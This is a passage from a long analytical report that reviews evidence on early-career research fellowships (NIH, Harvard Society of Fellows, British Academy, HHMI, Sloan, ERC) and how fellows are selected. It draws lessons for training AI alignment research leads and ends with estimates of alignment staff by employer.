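This was a demanding comparison in one respect, because everyone in the R01 group had already succeeded. Postdocs who left research or never won an R01 were not in it. But Tinkle and colleagues did not match people on their earlier achievements, and the awardees may have been the stronger students. Their results were:

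| | Early Independence awardees | First-time R01 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the award in its first six years | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| Won a further NIH research or career development grant | 51% | 53% |
| Won a further R01 | 44% | 43% |
| Average time to that R01, for those who won one | 4.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Thought their scientific thinking mature enough to shape a research programme when they applied* | 88% | 87% |
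| Felt prepared to manage technical staff when they applied* | 48% | 77% |
| Accepted a tenure-track post at another institution after the award* | 64% | 13% |

*Survey answers from 25 awardees and 39 R01 winners.

The awardees' papers also drew more citations. Their shorter training did not visibly hold back their research, but fewer of them felt ready to manage staff. The samples were so small that Tinkle and colleagues could detect only large differences in the survey answers, so the awardees may have been behind in other ways too.

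Some awardees wanted more help with running a group. One told Tinkle and colleagues that finding enough mentoring had taken several years. This person needed help setting up the group, guiding its members, and balancing research with teaching, but did not need help with research questions. NIH now expects the host to mentor awardees as it would an assistant professor. Such support costs less than a five-year postdoc and addresses the gap in preparation more directly.

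The award also counts as a first major NIH grant, so winners lose the early-stage status that improves newcomers' chances of an R01. Five of the 25 awardees in the survey said the award had unintended consequences for their careers, most commonly the loss of this status. A funder that gives people independence early can trigger other funders' time limits before those people have had time to produce much.

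Skipping the postdoc brought independence forward. Early Independence awardees who won an R01 did so an average of 4.5 years after the award began, which is probably five or six years after their degree or clinical training. The National Cancer Institute's K99 awardees took about ten years after the PhD to win one. But fewer than half of the Early Independence awardees had won an R01 when Tinkle and colleagues collected their data, and the average will rise as more of them do.

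These results support an early start for the small number of scientists whom universities and NIH had carefully chosen. They do not show whether most new PhDs could do the same, or whether the awardees would have done even better after two or three years in another laboratory. The German and British schemes recruit people with some postdoctoral experience, so their fellows could differ from NIH's because of country, selection or starting point. Some strong alignment candidates have no postdoctoral experience, and the NIH evidence is a reason not to require a postdoc, provided that new leaders get help with managing people.

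NIH cancelled the fiscal 2026 competition for the Early Independence Award, citing administrative changes to its funding process and delays in approvals, but existing awardees kept their grants. It has since reopened the competition for fiscal 2027 and expects to make about ten awards. Applications closed on 10 September 2026, reviewers will assess them in March 2027, and the first projects can start in August 2027.

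The new round accepts people who finish their degree or clinical training between 1 May 2025 and 30 September 2027. Some people who finished a little earlier have therefore lost their last chance to apply. A scheme with such a narrow window needs to run a competition every year, or automatically extend eligibility when it skips one.

### What forced turnover does

A host with a fixed number of groups can take on a new leader only when an existing one leaves. Suppose an institute has room for 45 groups. If leaders must leave after nine years, an average of five places open each year, compared with 1.5 if they stay for 30 years. Over 30 years, the nine-year limit would let the institute give about 150 people a group instead of 45.

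The institute still has only 45 leaders at a time. The field gains leaders only if those who leave keep running groups elsewhere, and if their new employers would not have filled those posts with equally good people. If every institute had a nine-year limit, leaders would have nowhere to settle. EMBL can have such a limit because the countries that pay for it have their own universities and institutes, and one of its purposes is to train scientists for them.

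Even a country with many universities may not have posts ready when researchers need them. Universität Konstanz reports on a study of researchers who had completed a habilitation, a junior professorship or a group leadership. Only 26 per cent became professors straight afterwards. Another 40 per cent got a permanent professorship over the next nine years, and about a third did not. The figures combine all three routes, so they don't measure the success of fixed-term groups alone, but they show that a trained leader may have to wait years for a professorship.

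German law also limits how long universities can employ postdocs on temporary contracts for further qualification, and a draft amendment keeps the limit at six years, according to Siegmund (2026), in *DFG Updates*. A leader who finishes a fellowship without a permanent post may therefore find it hard to get another temporary university job while looking for one.

Leaders start looking for their next job well before the term ends. In Heidler's cohort, whose grants usually ran for five years, appointments at professor level mostly came between the third and fifth years, and 45 per cent of the leaders had reached that level by the end of the fifth. This is good for the leaders, but it means many were applying for posts while their groups were busiest. A doctoral student who joins in the third or fourth year may also outlast the group. A six-year term may thus give a leader only three or four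 years to concentrate fully on research.

Fellows in the British schemes do not have to leave their universities when their fellowships end. Of 520 former University Research Fellows whose original host CRAC could identify, 265 still worked at that host. The Royal Society can fund a new fellow while the university keeps the old one, so the number of research leaders can grow without anybody leaving. This depends on the host being able to fund a permanent salary, which many small organisations cannot promise eight years ahead.

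Leaders may also move on without being forced to, as most of the surveyed Early Independence awardees did. The independent position that came with the award was not always a lasting faculty job, which gave them a reason to move.

Forced turnover therefore suits an institute that has many employers around it and can withstand regularly losing its best people. Alignment has far fewer places than biology where a group leader can continue the same work. Before adopting a nine-year limit, an alignment institute would need to find out which companies, universities and non-profits would hire its leaders to run alignment groups, and how many they could hire each year. If those employers could hire only two and the institute released five, the other three might have to stop leading alignment research just as they had become good at it.

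## Giving time without duties: societies of junior fellows

Unlike fixed-term group leaders, junior fellows have no staff to manage and no review to pass. A university pays these young scholars for about three years to study whatever they like and does not insist on a result. Admirers of these fellowships often point to the famous scholars who have held one at Harvard.

### An alternative to the PhD

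Abbott Lawrence Lowell, Harvard's president from 1909 to 1933, thought that American graduate schools had become a "mass production of mediocrity". In 1926 he appointed a committee to study European fellowships, especially the prize fellowships at Trinity College, Cambridge. *Society of Fellows*, a 1950s article by Demos in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that one committee member, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, concluded that Trinity's fellows did well because they had money, lodgings, freedom from routine tasks, and the company of people with very different interests.

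Lowell twice asked a large foundation for the $1.5 million he thought a similar society would need. The foundation refused both times, so he paid for it himself, which he said took "nearly all I had". The Society of Fellows held its first dinner in September 1933.

Lowell meant the fellowship to replace the PhD for a few exceptional people, but it gradually became a postdoctoral position. By 1981 most new fellows had finished their PhD coursework, and fellows generally used the time for dissertation research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *An Academic Free Lunch* (1981). All 39 junior fellows listed in the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Society of Fellows 2026/2027* have doctorates.

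Edward Tenner, a former junior fellow, wrote in Harvard Magazine in 1998 that the fellowship had changed from the last major award for promise into the first big prize for achievement. He put it on a par with an assistant professorship at a major research university, and said that a significant number of successful nominees took such a post instead. Anyone with that choice does not need the fellowship to become a PI. Accepting it may delay starting their own group by up to three years, but it gives them more freedom than a new professor has.

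### Three meals a week

Fellows do have a few obligations. The Harvard Society of Fellows requires them to live near the university, work full-time in an office or laboratory there during term, and attend three meals a week. By tradition the meals are two lunches and a Monday dinner with the senior fellows, the Harvard professors who run the society and elect its members.

The dinners put Whitehead's point about company into practice. Two early fellows quoted by Demos said that senior fellows and guests sat scattered among the junior fellows, and nobody gave a prepared talk. One junior fellow told Demos that people weren't afraid to ask elementary questions about each other's projects. Fellows have also used their freedom for things no research grant would cover. Around 2000, The Harvard Crimson found one taking an undergraduate Korean course and another who had spent a year teaching at a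 local public school.

This freedom is probably greater for historians, who can choose almost any topic, than for experimental scientists. The society gives fellows no research budget, so an experimental scientist usually needs a professor's laboratory and equipment, and must choose a topic that a laboratory is willing to host. One scientist told Tenner that the society was a "humanizing" contrast to her laboratory work, which she regarded as her real business.

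Other universities have adapted the model. Tenner says that junior fellows at Michigan and Columbia also teach. Dartmouth College started its society in 2014 because it had many undergraduates and professors but few people in between. The Dartmouth Independent reports that the society supports nine fellows a year, who do research for three years and teach undergraduates in the second and third. This gives them some practice in guiding beginners, though teaching a course differs from running a research project. Oxford and Cambridge colleges still elect junior research fellows, usually for three or four years with little compulsory teaching. The Miller Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, supports postdoctoral scientists in basic research.

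### What a list of famous alumni cannot show

Harvard's former junior fellows include the linguist Noam Chomsky, the biologist E. O. Wilson and, by 1998, eight Nobel laureates. By about 2000, more than 85 of roughly 450 former fellows, nearly one in five, had received tenure at Harvard. Comparing this with the far lower rate for people with PhDs in general would be misleading, because the senior fellows pick a handful of scholars from a group whose teachers already consider them exceptional.

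The useful base rate is the success rate among candidates who were interviewed but not elected. If, for example, 15 per cent of them later won tenure at Harvard, the fellowship would account for at most 4 percentage points of the fellows' 19 per cent rate. If 5 per cent did, it might account for as many as 14. The list of famous alumni would be the same in either case, so it can't be used to estimate the fellowship's effect.

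A fair comparison would also need to:

- count every fellow, not only the well-known ones;
- compare people from the same years and subjects, since a classicist cannot win a Nobel Prize in physics;
- use an outcome that does not depend on being at Harvard, where professors get to know the fellows before they apply for jobs.

Nobel Prizes are a poor measure for another reason. With only eight laureates, chance alone could easily have halved or nearly doubled the number.

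Neither Tenner, the student newspaper nor the society reports what happened to the nominees the senior fellows rejected, and I found no controlled study of a junior fellows' society. Tenner concluded that "it cannot be proved that the society has made a difference" by the usual measures, such as tenure, publications and prizes. He argued that its main purpose had always been to teach scholarly ethics and bring together people from different fields.

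The society might be able to do the study. It evidently keeps some records, because senior fellows know when a candidate has been nominated before. If it still has the names of people it interviewed 20 or 30 years ago, anyone could look up their careers. A new fellowship would have to wait decades for the same evidence.

### The British Academy's fellows

A larger scheme in Britain offers some evidence about unsuccessful applicants. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run Postdoctoral Fellowships since 1986 and now awards about 45 a year. Like junior fellowships, they free the holder from most teaching and administration, in this case for three years. But the fellows work at universities across the country and do not have weekly dinners together.

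*Career tracking of British Academy funded early-career researchers* (Mellors-Bourne, Boddy and Jonsas, 2025) reports survey answers from 749 former fellows. Of those working in universities, 91 per cent had a permanent post, and 48 per cent had one by the year their fellowship ended. Most (85 per cent) said the award had made it easier to get their first permanent job.

They also looked up 78 people who had applied for fellowships starting between 2018 and 2020 and reached the second stage of selection but did not win one. Ninety per cent of these rejected applicants worked in universities, compared with 95 per cent of 57 fellows from the same years. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of the rejected applicants to 14 points in favour of the fellows. The gap may also be inflated, because the data on fellows came from a survey that under-represented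 people outside universities, while the data on rejected applicants came from web searches.

More of the fellows were still at the most junior academic grade, probably because they had spent three years on the fellowship while the others could look for ordinary posts. Mellors-Bourne and colleagues think a comparison a few years later would be more revealing.

In 2017, extra government money allowed the British Academy to fund 40 more fellows on top of its usual 45. Only 61 people answered the survey, but about nine in ten respondents in each group were working in universities. This is weak evidence that the academy could nearly double the scheme without choosing noticeably worse people. It doesn't show whether the extra 40 needed the fellowship.

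### Freedom for established scientists

The best evidence on how freedom affects research comes from a different kind of award, given by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit that funds biomedical scientists as individuals rather than for particular projects. In the 1990s it usually appointed them for five years and renewed the appointment at least once. Scientists it dropped received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with others who depended mainly on NIH grants.

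They had no data on HHMI's runners-up, so they built a comparison group in five steps:

1. **Find similar people.** They chose 393 biomedical scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships.
2. **Estimate each person's chance of an HHMI appointment.** They based this on highly cited papers from the person's own laboratory, NIH funding, gender, type of degree and similar facts.
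3. **Drop people with no counterpart.** Four HHMI investigators had records too strong to match, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.
4. **Weight the prize winners.** If p is someone's estimated chance of appointment, that person counts as p/(1 − p) people. A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance counts as one person, and one with a 10 per cent chance as a ninth of a person.
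5. **Compare changes.** They measured how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

By this method, HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The investigators also had more failures, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. They changed topics more than the prize winners did, and NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores. The two groups' output was almost the same for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five.

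The increase in failures is the best sign that freedom changed how people worked. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect more successes but not more failures. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks anyway.

The 97 per cent estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from an increase of about a quarter to a tripling. The blog Nintil points out that a simpler before-and-after comparison in the same paper gives an increase less than half as large. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher figure because HHMI investigators had unusually productive years just before their appointment, which makes the later gain look smaller.

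Nintil's main objection is to the comparison group. Before appointment, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prize winners. The facts used to predict appointment explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in who was appointed, and the judges had also studied each candidate's work and plans in depth. Weighting favours prize winners with outstanding early records, some of whom may have been lucky. Their later results would then tend to be weaker, while the investigators, if they were truly better, would keep improving. This could produce much of the gap even if HHMI appointment had no effect.

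Nintil also describes an evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists generous, flexible funding for up to five years. The evaluation compared 35 winners with finalists who narrowly missed out and with other groups. The winners produced more highly cited work, but they had somewhat stronger records to begin with and did not publish more per dollar received. About 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants still did at least part of the research they had proposed.

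HHMI's investigators were already PIs when it appointed them. Only people with tenured or tenure-track posts were eligible, and they typically led groups of 10 to 25. The study therefore concerns the effect of freedom on people who were already what Laudel and Gläser call masters, so a funder cannot learn from it whether freedom helps anyone become one.

The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 young scientists who later won early-career prizes, or 1.1 each, compared with 0.2 for each prize winner in the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the best students may have sought out HHMI laboratories, so the investigators' training may not have been any better.

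### Which ingredient might matter

Fellows value time for research most. Nearly 90 per cent of the former British Academy fellows called the extra time very valuable. People without teaching duties, including many alignment researchers, would gain less from it.

Azoulay and colleagues favour tolerance of failure as the explanation. In a model by co-author Gustavo Manso, a funder gets people to try new approaches by forgiving early failure and rewarding long-term success. HHMI did both. It ended about 16 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent at the next, and how much scientists had published affected only the later decision.

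Harvard's society does not penalize failure at all during the three-year fellowship, but hiring committees judge the fellow's record afterward. HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, so a junior fellow who tried something equally ambitious might be looking for a job with few results.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, give another reason to doubt that a few free years make young researchers bolder. They asked professors across the United States how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but had no such effect on those without tenure. Even where grant design mattered, making a grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer changed the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The survey recorded only stated intentions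 and included no postdocs, but its results fit the idea that people take more risks when their jobs are secure.

**Company** is the hardest ingredient to test because all of a society's fellows receive it. Jacob Hacker, a junior fellow in 2000, told the student newspaper that the lavish meals were a way of bringing people together "across fields and generations". HHMI holds annual meetings where its scientists criticise one another's work. Just over half of the former British Academy fellows valued contact with other fellows, although their scheme included no regular meals. Company costs little compared with salaries, so a funder could reasonably provide it without waiting for better evidence.

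Prestige may help fellows get jobs. One former British Academy fellow had never been shortlisted for a permanent post before the award, but was shortlisted for the first two lectureships they applied for afterwards. The award also gave fellows time to publish, so we can't tell how much its name contributed. A separate study that Azoulay and colleagues cite found that an HHMI appointment had only a very modest effect on citations of papers the scientist had already published. This is weak evidence about hiring, because the study measured citations and the scientists were already well known. A new fellowship has no established reputation to help its fellows.

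### Choosing problems without directing people

A junior fellow gets three years' practice in choosing problems, which a research lead has to do well. But the fellow has no team, and so gets no practice in hiring, dividing up work or helping someone whose project is failing. The British Academy survey measured how late these experiences came:

| Former fellows now working in universities who had… | By the year the fellowship ended | By 2024 |
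|---|---|---|
| Published a significant work as lead author | 83% | 99% |
| Won a significant research grant | 18% | 71% |
| Recruited a researcher | 11% | 49% |
| Supervised a doctoral student to completion | 3% | 72% |

By the end of their awards, nearly all of the Royal Society's recent University Research Fellows had recruited a researcher and seen a doctoral student finish. Comparing the British Academy's fellows with them is unfair, because the Royal Society's fellowship lasts eight years, pays for staff and goes to scientists, who more often work in groups. Many humanities scholars never need a team. Still, fellows who receive only time do not usually gain experience leading people.

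The founders of Harvard's Society of Fellows hoped it would also produce leaders outside scholarship. Tenner found that few former fellows had become political or business leaders, and that those who reached high office were generally advisers rather than executives. Since the society selects scholars, this is better evidence of whom it chooses than of how the fellowship affects them.

Most British Academy fellows eventually supervised doctoral students, usually in later university jobs that came with students. Someone leaving a similar fellowship in alignment might join an organisation with no students and few junior staff. Unless the fellowship had given them one or two people to direct, they could remain excellent solitary researchers for a long time.

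## Choosing the fellows

Harvard's senior fellows choose from people other scholars have nominated, while NIH and the ERC let researchers apply for themselves. Funders also decide whether to judge the person or the research plan, whether to look for proven achievement or promise, and whether to interview candidates. These choices affect how much the award can help, because some winners need it more than others.

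A panel that backs the people most likely to succeed may pick those who need the award least. Suppose one candidate has a 90 per cent chance of becoming a research lead without a fellowship and a 95 per cent chance with it, while another would go from 30 to 50 per cent. The first is more likely to succeed, but funding the second adds four times as much to the expected number of leads. Panels cannot determine these probabilities from an application, but some eligibility rules serve as a crude substitute. NIH, for example, does not give a K99 to anyone who is already independent.

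### Who gets considered

A department head or another senior researcher must nominate candidates for a Sloan Research Fellowship. The Sloan Foundation accepts at most three nominees per department in each field, so large departments may have to choose among their staff first. Vanderbilt University's *Limited Submission Opportunity* (2026) set an internal deadline of 1 July, eleven weeks before the Foundation's own. The Foundation never sees the people a department turns down, so it can't correct a poor choice or find out what became of them.

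A weakness of open application is that some good people don't apply. Only about 20 per cent of ERC applicants between 2007 and 2013 were women, but Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, found that gender did not significantly affect who won. The shortage of female winners therefore arose mainly before the panels met. Nominators could encourage people who would not put themselves forward, or they could recommend people like themselves. A funder can get some of the benefits of both methods by accepting applications from anyone and asking senior researchers to suggest people to invite.

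Sloan's selection committees find reference letters from co-authors and mentors less useful than letters from people with more professional distance. But in a small field such as alignment, the few people who understand a candidate's work have often supervised or collaborated with them.

### Sloan Fellowships and the prize count

The Sloan Fellowship mainly recognizes people who are already on the faculty. Candidates must work in one of seven fields at an American or Canadian institution. According to UW–Madison (2026), the Foundation chose 126 fellows from more than 1,000 nominees in 2026, or roughly one in eight. In each field, a committee of three or four scientists reads each nominee's CV, two papers, a one-page statement, the nomination and three further letters.

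The Sloan Foundation wants nominees to have a strong record of independent research, and says they are normally several years past the PhD. According to its FAQ, it no longer requires them to be within six years of the PhD. Both policies favour people who have already shown that they can lead.

The $75,000 is far less than an R00 provides, so if a Sloan Fellowship changes careers, it probably does so mostly by certification.

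The Sloan Foundation's *2025 Sloan Research Fellows Announced* (2025) attributes the award's prestige partly to its former fellows, who then included 58 Nobel laureates and 17 Fields medallists. The University of California (2026) put the number of Nobel Prizes at 59 the following February. We can't tell from these numbers, or from Harvard's list of famous junior fellows, how much of the fellows' success came from good selection and how much from the fellowships' help.

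To see why, suppose a scheme has considered 10,000 nominees over several decades and funded 1,000. The nominees include 200 exceptional scientists, each with a 25 per cent chance of winning a major prize without the fellowship, and none of the other nominees ever wins one. In one version, the panel is good at spotting exceptional scientists but the fellowship doesn't change their chances. In the other, the panel is worse at spotting them but the fellowship doubles their chances.

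| | Good picking, no help | Worse picking, real help |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional people among the 1,000 fellows | 160 | 80 |
| Each one's chance of a major prize | 25% | 50% |
| **Prizes won by fellows** | **40** | **40** |
| Exceptional people among the 9,000 rejected nominees | 40 | 120 |
| Prizes won by rejected nominees, at 25% each | 10 | 30 |
| Fellows' prize rate compared with rejected nominees' | 36 times as high | 12 times as high |

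The prize count is the same in both versions, so it can't show whether the award helped. Comparing fellows with all the rejected nominees is more misleading, because the fellows look furthest ahead in the first version, where the award did nothing. Only a comparison between equally exceptional people gives the right answer, which is 25 per cent against 25 in the first version and 50 against 25 in the second.

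No published study appears to make such a comparison for Sloan Fellows. The nearest evidence is the study by Azoulay and co-authors of how an HHMI appointment affected citations of papers the scientist had already published. The gain was small overall, but larger when the quality of a paper was uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status. If hiring committees respond in the same way, a label helps unknown researchers most, and a funder gets less from giving it to people with established reputations.

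Different funders can also count the same prize. Three of the 2026 Sloan Fellows had earlier been junior fellows at Harvard (Harvard Society of Fellows, *Three former Junior Fellows awarded Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowships*, 2026). If one of them wins a Nobel Prize, the prize will appear in both schemes' totals.

### The person or the plan

The K99/R00 is meant to back a person, but its reviewers seem to give most weight to the project. The team that evaluated the National Cancer Institute's K99s also analysed how reviewers had scored applications from fiscal 2010 to 2017. The reviewers assigned to an application scored it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) on five criteria. The voting panel members also gave overall scores, which did not have to be an average of the five. For applications that panels discussed, the criteria tracked the overall score as follows:

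| Criterion | Share of the variation in overall scores that it explains |
|---|---|
| Research plan | 62% |
| Candidate | 42% |
| Career development plan | 40% |
| Mentors | 31% |
| Environment and the institution's commitment | 24% |

The shares overlap, because applications that did well on one criterion tended to do well on others. The correlation with the overall score was 0.78 for the research plan and 0.49 for the environment, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Applications whose plans averaged between 1 and 2 had fundable overall scores regardless of their other scores, but a perfect score for the candidate did not guarantee a fundable overall score.

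Reviewers may care about the environment more than these figures suggest. They rated most applicants' mentors and institutions excellent or better, so those ratings did little to distinguish applicants. Scores for plans varied much more.

A good plan is also evidence about the candidate, because choosing a problem and working out how to attack it is much of what distinguishes a colleague from an apprentice. However, mentors may have helped write the plan, and it doesn't show whether the candidate can manage anyone. A funder that wants research leads could ask for a reference from someone the candidate has supervised, and use an interview to test how well the candidate can defend and change the plan without help.

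### Track records and unusual work

Panels that judge promise by past papers can disadvantage people who have done unusual research. Veugelers and colleagues studied about 10,000 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013, when the ERC described its mission as "high risk/high gain" research. They could not read the proposals or see the scores, so they used publications from the previous five years to measure applicants' willingness to take risks.

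A paper counted as highly novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and if those journals were different enough to put it in the top 1 per cent for its field and year. Such papers are more likely than others to be either highly cited or barely cited. About 14 per cent of applicants had written at least one.

Veugelers and colleagues then estimated how a highly novel paper affected an applicant's chances, adjusting for field, country, number of publications and other facts. Suppose an early-career applicant with neither a highly novel nor a highly cited paper had a 10 per cent chance of winning. Their estimates imply the following chances for otherwise similar applicants:

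| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 6% |
| Both | 16% |
| Highly cited only | 21% |

Having one highly cited paper roughly doubled an applicant's chances, but applicants who also had a highly novel paper lost part of that advantage. This penalty appeared both when panels read short proposals and CVs and when they read full proposals and interviewed applicants.

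The finding depends on how it is measured. Before adjustment, applicants with highly novel papers did not have clearly lower success rates overall. The penalty was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues counted the most novel 5 per cent of papers instead of 1 per cent. They describe it as larger for early-career applicants than for established ones, but the two estimates are close. That difference appeared in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty was greater for applicants at less prestigious host institutions.

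Veugelers and colleagues also describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave worse scores to more novel proposals. This is more direct than their own evidence because the reviewers were judging the proposals themselves. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), found that scientists with records of novel research were more likely to apply to a Swiss programme but received lower ratings and fewer grants.

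There are several possible reasons. Novel papers take longer to attract citations, and many of those citations come from other disciplines, whereas each ERC panel covers a group of related subjects. Panels also try to reach consensus, which hurts proposals that divide them. Removing outside reviewers may not be enough. Staff at the US National Science Foundation could fund risky projects on their own authority, but they routinely spent only a small part of the money available. A panel could instead let each member pick one application to fund regardless of its average score, excluding those from the member's own students or collaborators.

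Winners took more risks afterwards relative to applicants who failed at the second step, but not relative to unfunded applicants in general. This result pools all career stages and measures risk-taking by the likelihood of publishing highly novel work. Established researchers showed no gain on either comparison.

Early-career winners did show a gain relative to second-step losers, which Veugelers and colleagues emphasise, and a somewhat smaller one relative to all unfunded early-career applicants. Much of the gap between winners and second-step losers opened because the losers' output of highly novel work fell after their rejection, while the winners' rose only slightly. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that panels do not reward risk.

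The gain disappeared when they used the milder definition of novelty or a different measure of unusual work. Ciarli and colleagues also found no gain. So there is only weak evidence that ERC grants protect young researchers' freedom to take risks. If the suggestion about unsuccessful applicants is right, a panel's preferences also influence the research of people it never funds.

### How well scores predict success

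Few studies test whether the winners with the best scores go on to do best. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) describes a 2018 study by Haggerty and Fenton, which found that just over half of NIH grant recipients became consistently successful at winning new grants, and that a high score on the first application predicted this well. But NIH reviewers judged both the first applications and the later ones, so the result may partly reflect skill at writing applications those reviewers like.

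Scores seem to sort applicants roughly. Among unfunded K99 applicants at the cancer institute, those whose proposals panels had discussed later won more R01-type grants than the rest. ERC panels also tended to choose people who kept producing highly cited papers. Veugelers and colleagues found no sign that the grant itself made such papers more likely, so they attribute the winners' excellence mainly to selection.

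Finer distinctions between applicants are much less reliable. In the Dutch, ERC and 14-programme comparisons, applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost mostly went on to publish equally well. A panel with ten awards and 40 good applicants can probably identify the top half, but it has little basis for ranking the tenth applicant above the eleventh.

A funder could therefore make awards to the clearest cases directly and draw lots among the applicants near the funding line. The team that replicated the Matthew effect suggests that this might also reduce the reputational effects of winning or losing. The draw would give the funder a fair comparison group, since only luck would separate winners from losers, but a small scheme would need to run for many years before the funder learned much from it.

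Funders who want to test their own scores need to follow rejected applicants too. All the winners scored well, so their scores differ too little to predict much, even if the panel is good at ruling out weak candidates.

### A few institutions win most of the awards

Stanford researchers had won 237 K99s by the end of 2022, according to Woitowich and colleagues, while the median institution with any had four. Stanford had more than the 134 institutions with the fewest awards combined. A tenth of the institutions had 54 per cent of all K99 holders.

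Sloan Fellowships are concentrated at a few universities too. Six universities (Chicago, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard and Princeton) account for 45 of the 126 fellows on the Sloan Foundation's 2026 list. Counting former students strengthens the pattern. MIT (2026) reports that 22 of its alumni were among the winners, in addition to eight of its faculty.

This does not prove favouritism, because strong postdocs gather in strong laboratories and large universities submit more applications. Success rates are more telling. Among institutions that submitted at least 20 K99 applications to the cancer institute, they ranged from under 6 per cent to 50 per cent. Some of that spread would come from chance, because 20 applications is a small number, and some from differences in the quality of candidates.

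A funder can also check its panels for a double standard by comparing how fellows do later. If panels demand more from candidates at less famous hosts, the fellows chosen from those hosts should on average outperform fellows from famous ones. K99 fellows from less well-funded institutions did no better later than the others, which is mild evidence against a double standard. This comparison leaves out good candidates who never competed because they had weaker mentoring or lacked help with the application.

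In a field with only a few established groups, most candidates and panel members will come from those groups. Conflict-of-interest rules that bar a candidate's mentor from the panel but allow the mentor's close colleagues may achieve little. Reviewers from neighbouring fields could help, though they may find it harder to tell a good alignment agenda from a fashionable one.

### Keeping near-losers in the field

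Veugelers and colleagues report that about 37 per cent of unsuccessful ERC Starting Grant applicants reapply, and that 43 per cent of those who do win a grant. So about one in six applicants the ERC first rejects eventually wins.

K99 applicants also do better on a second attempt. At the cancer institute, 36 per cent of resubmissions succeeded, compared with about 14 per cent of first submissions. Some of the improvement may come from reviewers' comments, but people with encouraging scores are more likely to resubmit, so the resubmitters were probably stronger to begin with.

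A small field loses people when rejected applicants don't try again. Wang and colleagues saw this at the NIH, where some applicants who narrowly missed funding disappeared from the system. The Sloan Foundation lets senior researchers renominate people, but unsuccessful nominees get no feedback and can't know whether they came close.

A funder can help near-losers cheaply:

- Besides telling them how close they came, it can explain the main objection.
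- It can let them skip the first step next time, or have an experienced researcher help them to revise the plan. The replication team recommends both fast-tracking and this kind of support.
- It can pay a small bridge grant. Six months' salary for five near-losers costs as much as two and a half years' salary for one fellow.
- It can pass strong applications to other funders, with the applicants' permission. In some countries, ERC applicants who pass the first step but do not win already receive runner-up funding from other sources.

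An invitation to reapply is useless if eligibility ends soon after the first rejection, so time limits need to leave room for a second application. A scheme for people within three years of the PhD that holds one competition every two years would give many applicants only one chance.

### Signs that selection is failing

Equal results for near-winners and near-losers are not such a sign, because a panel should not expect to tell those two groups apart. Several other patterns should worry a funder:

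- **Rank predicts nothing among the rejected.** None of these people got the award, so if those whom the panel placed highest do no better than those it placed lowest, the panel was guessing or looking for the wrong things.
- **Most winners already had an equally good offer.** The scheme is then mostly finding leaders who would have emerged without it.
- **Reviewers give nearly everyone the same mark on a criterion that is supposed to matter.** If all the candidates receive excellent marks for leadership, the panel is choosing on something else.
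- **Applications become more alike each year.** Researchers may be copying earlier winners or keeping their unusual ideas for somebody else, and the panel can't choose proposals that nobody submits.
- **The same few mentors supply the winners at a higher rate than their share of strong applications.** This needs several years of data, because a single cohort is too small.
- **Fellows publish well but never direct anyone.** The panel may be picking excellent colleagues when the field needs masters, although a fellowship that provides no money for staff would produce the same pattern with perfect selection.

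## Where alignment research leads work and how they are made now

Universities employ roughly a fifth of alignment researchers, whereas people who design academic fellowships can usually assume that universities employ most of a field's researchers.

### Who employs the researchers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that do technical work on AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs. McAleese estimated that they had 604 full-time staff or the equivalent. Adding up the list by type of employer gives the following:

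| Employer | Technical staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies, almost entirely the UK's AI Security Institute | 51 | 8% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Non-profits and start-ups | 332 | 55% |

McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". The total is probably too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had estimated 30. Another noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for earlier years upwards, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. McAleese accepted that the company figures might be underestimates, because the companies are growing quickly and some of their staff work on safety only part of the time.

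Even if the true number is 1,200, the field is small by academic standards. The ERC expected the winners of one Starting Grant round to create more than twice that many jobs. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

Most of the employers are also small, and many are new. Of the 66 active employers on McAleese's list, 38 have five people or fewer, and 30 started in 2023 or later. McAleese estimates that the number of technical staff grows by 21 per cent a year, though some teams are growing much faster.

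### What is scarce

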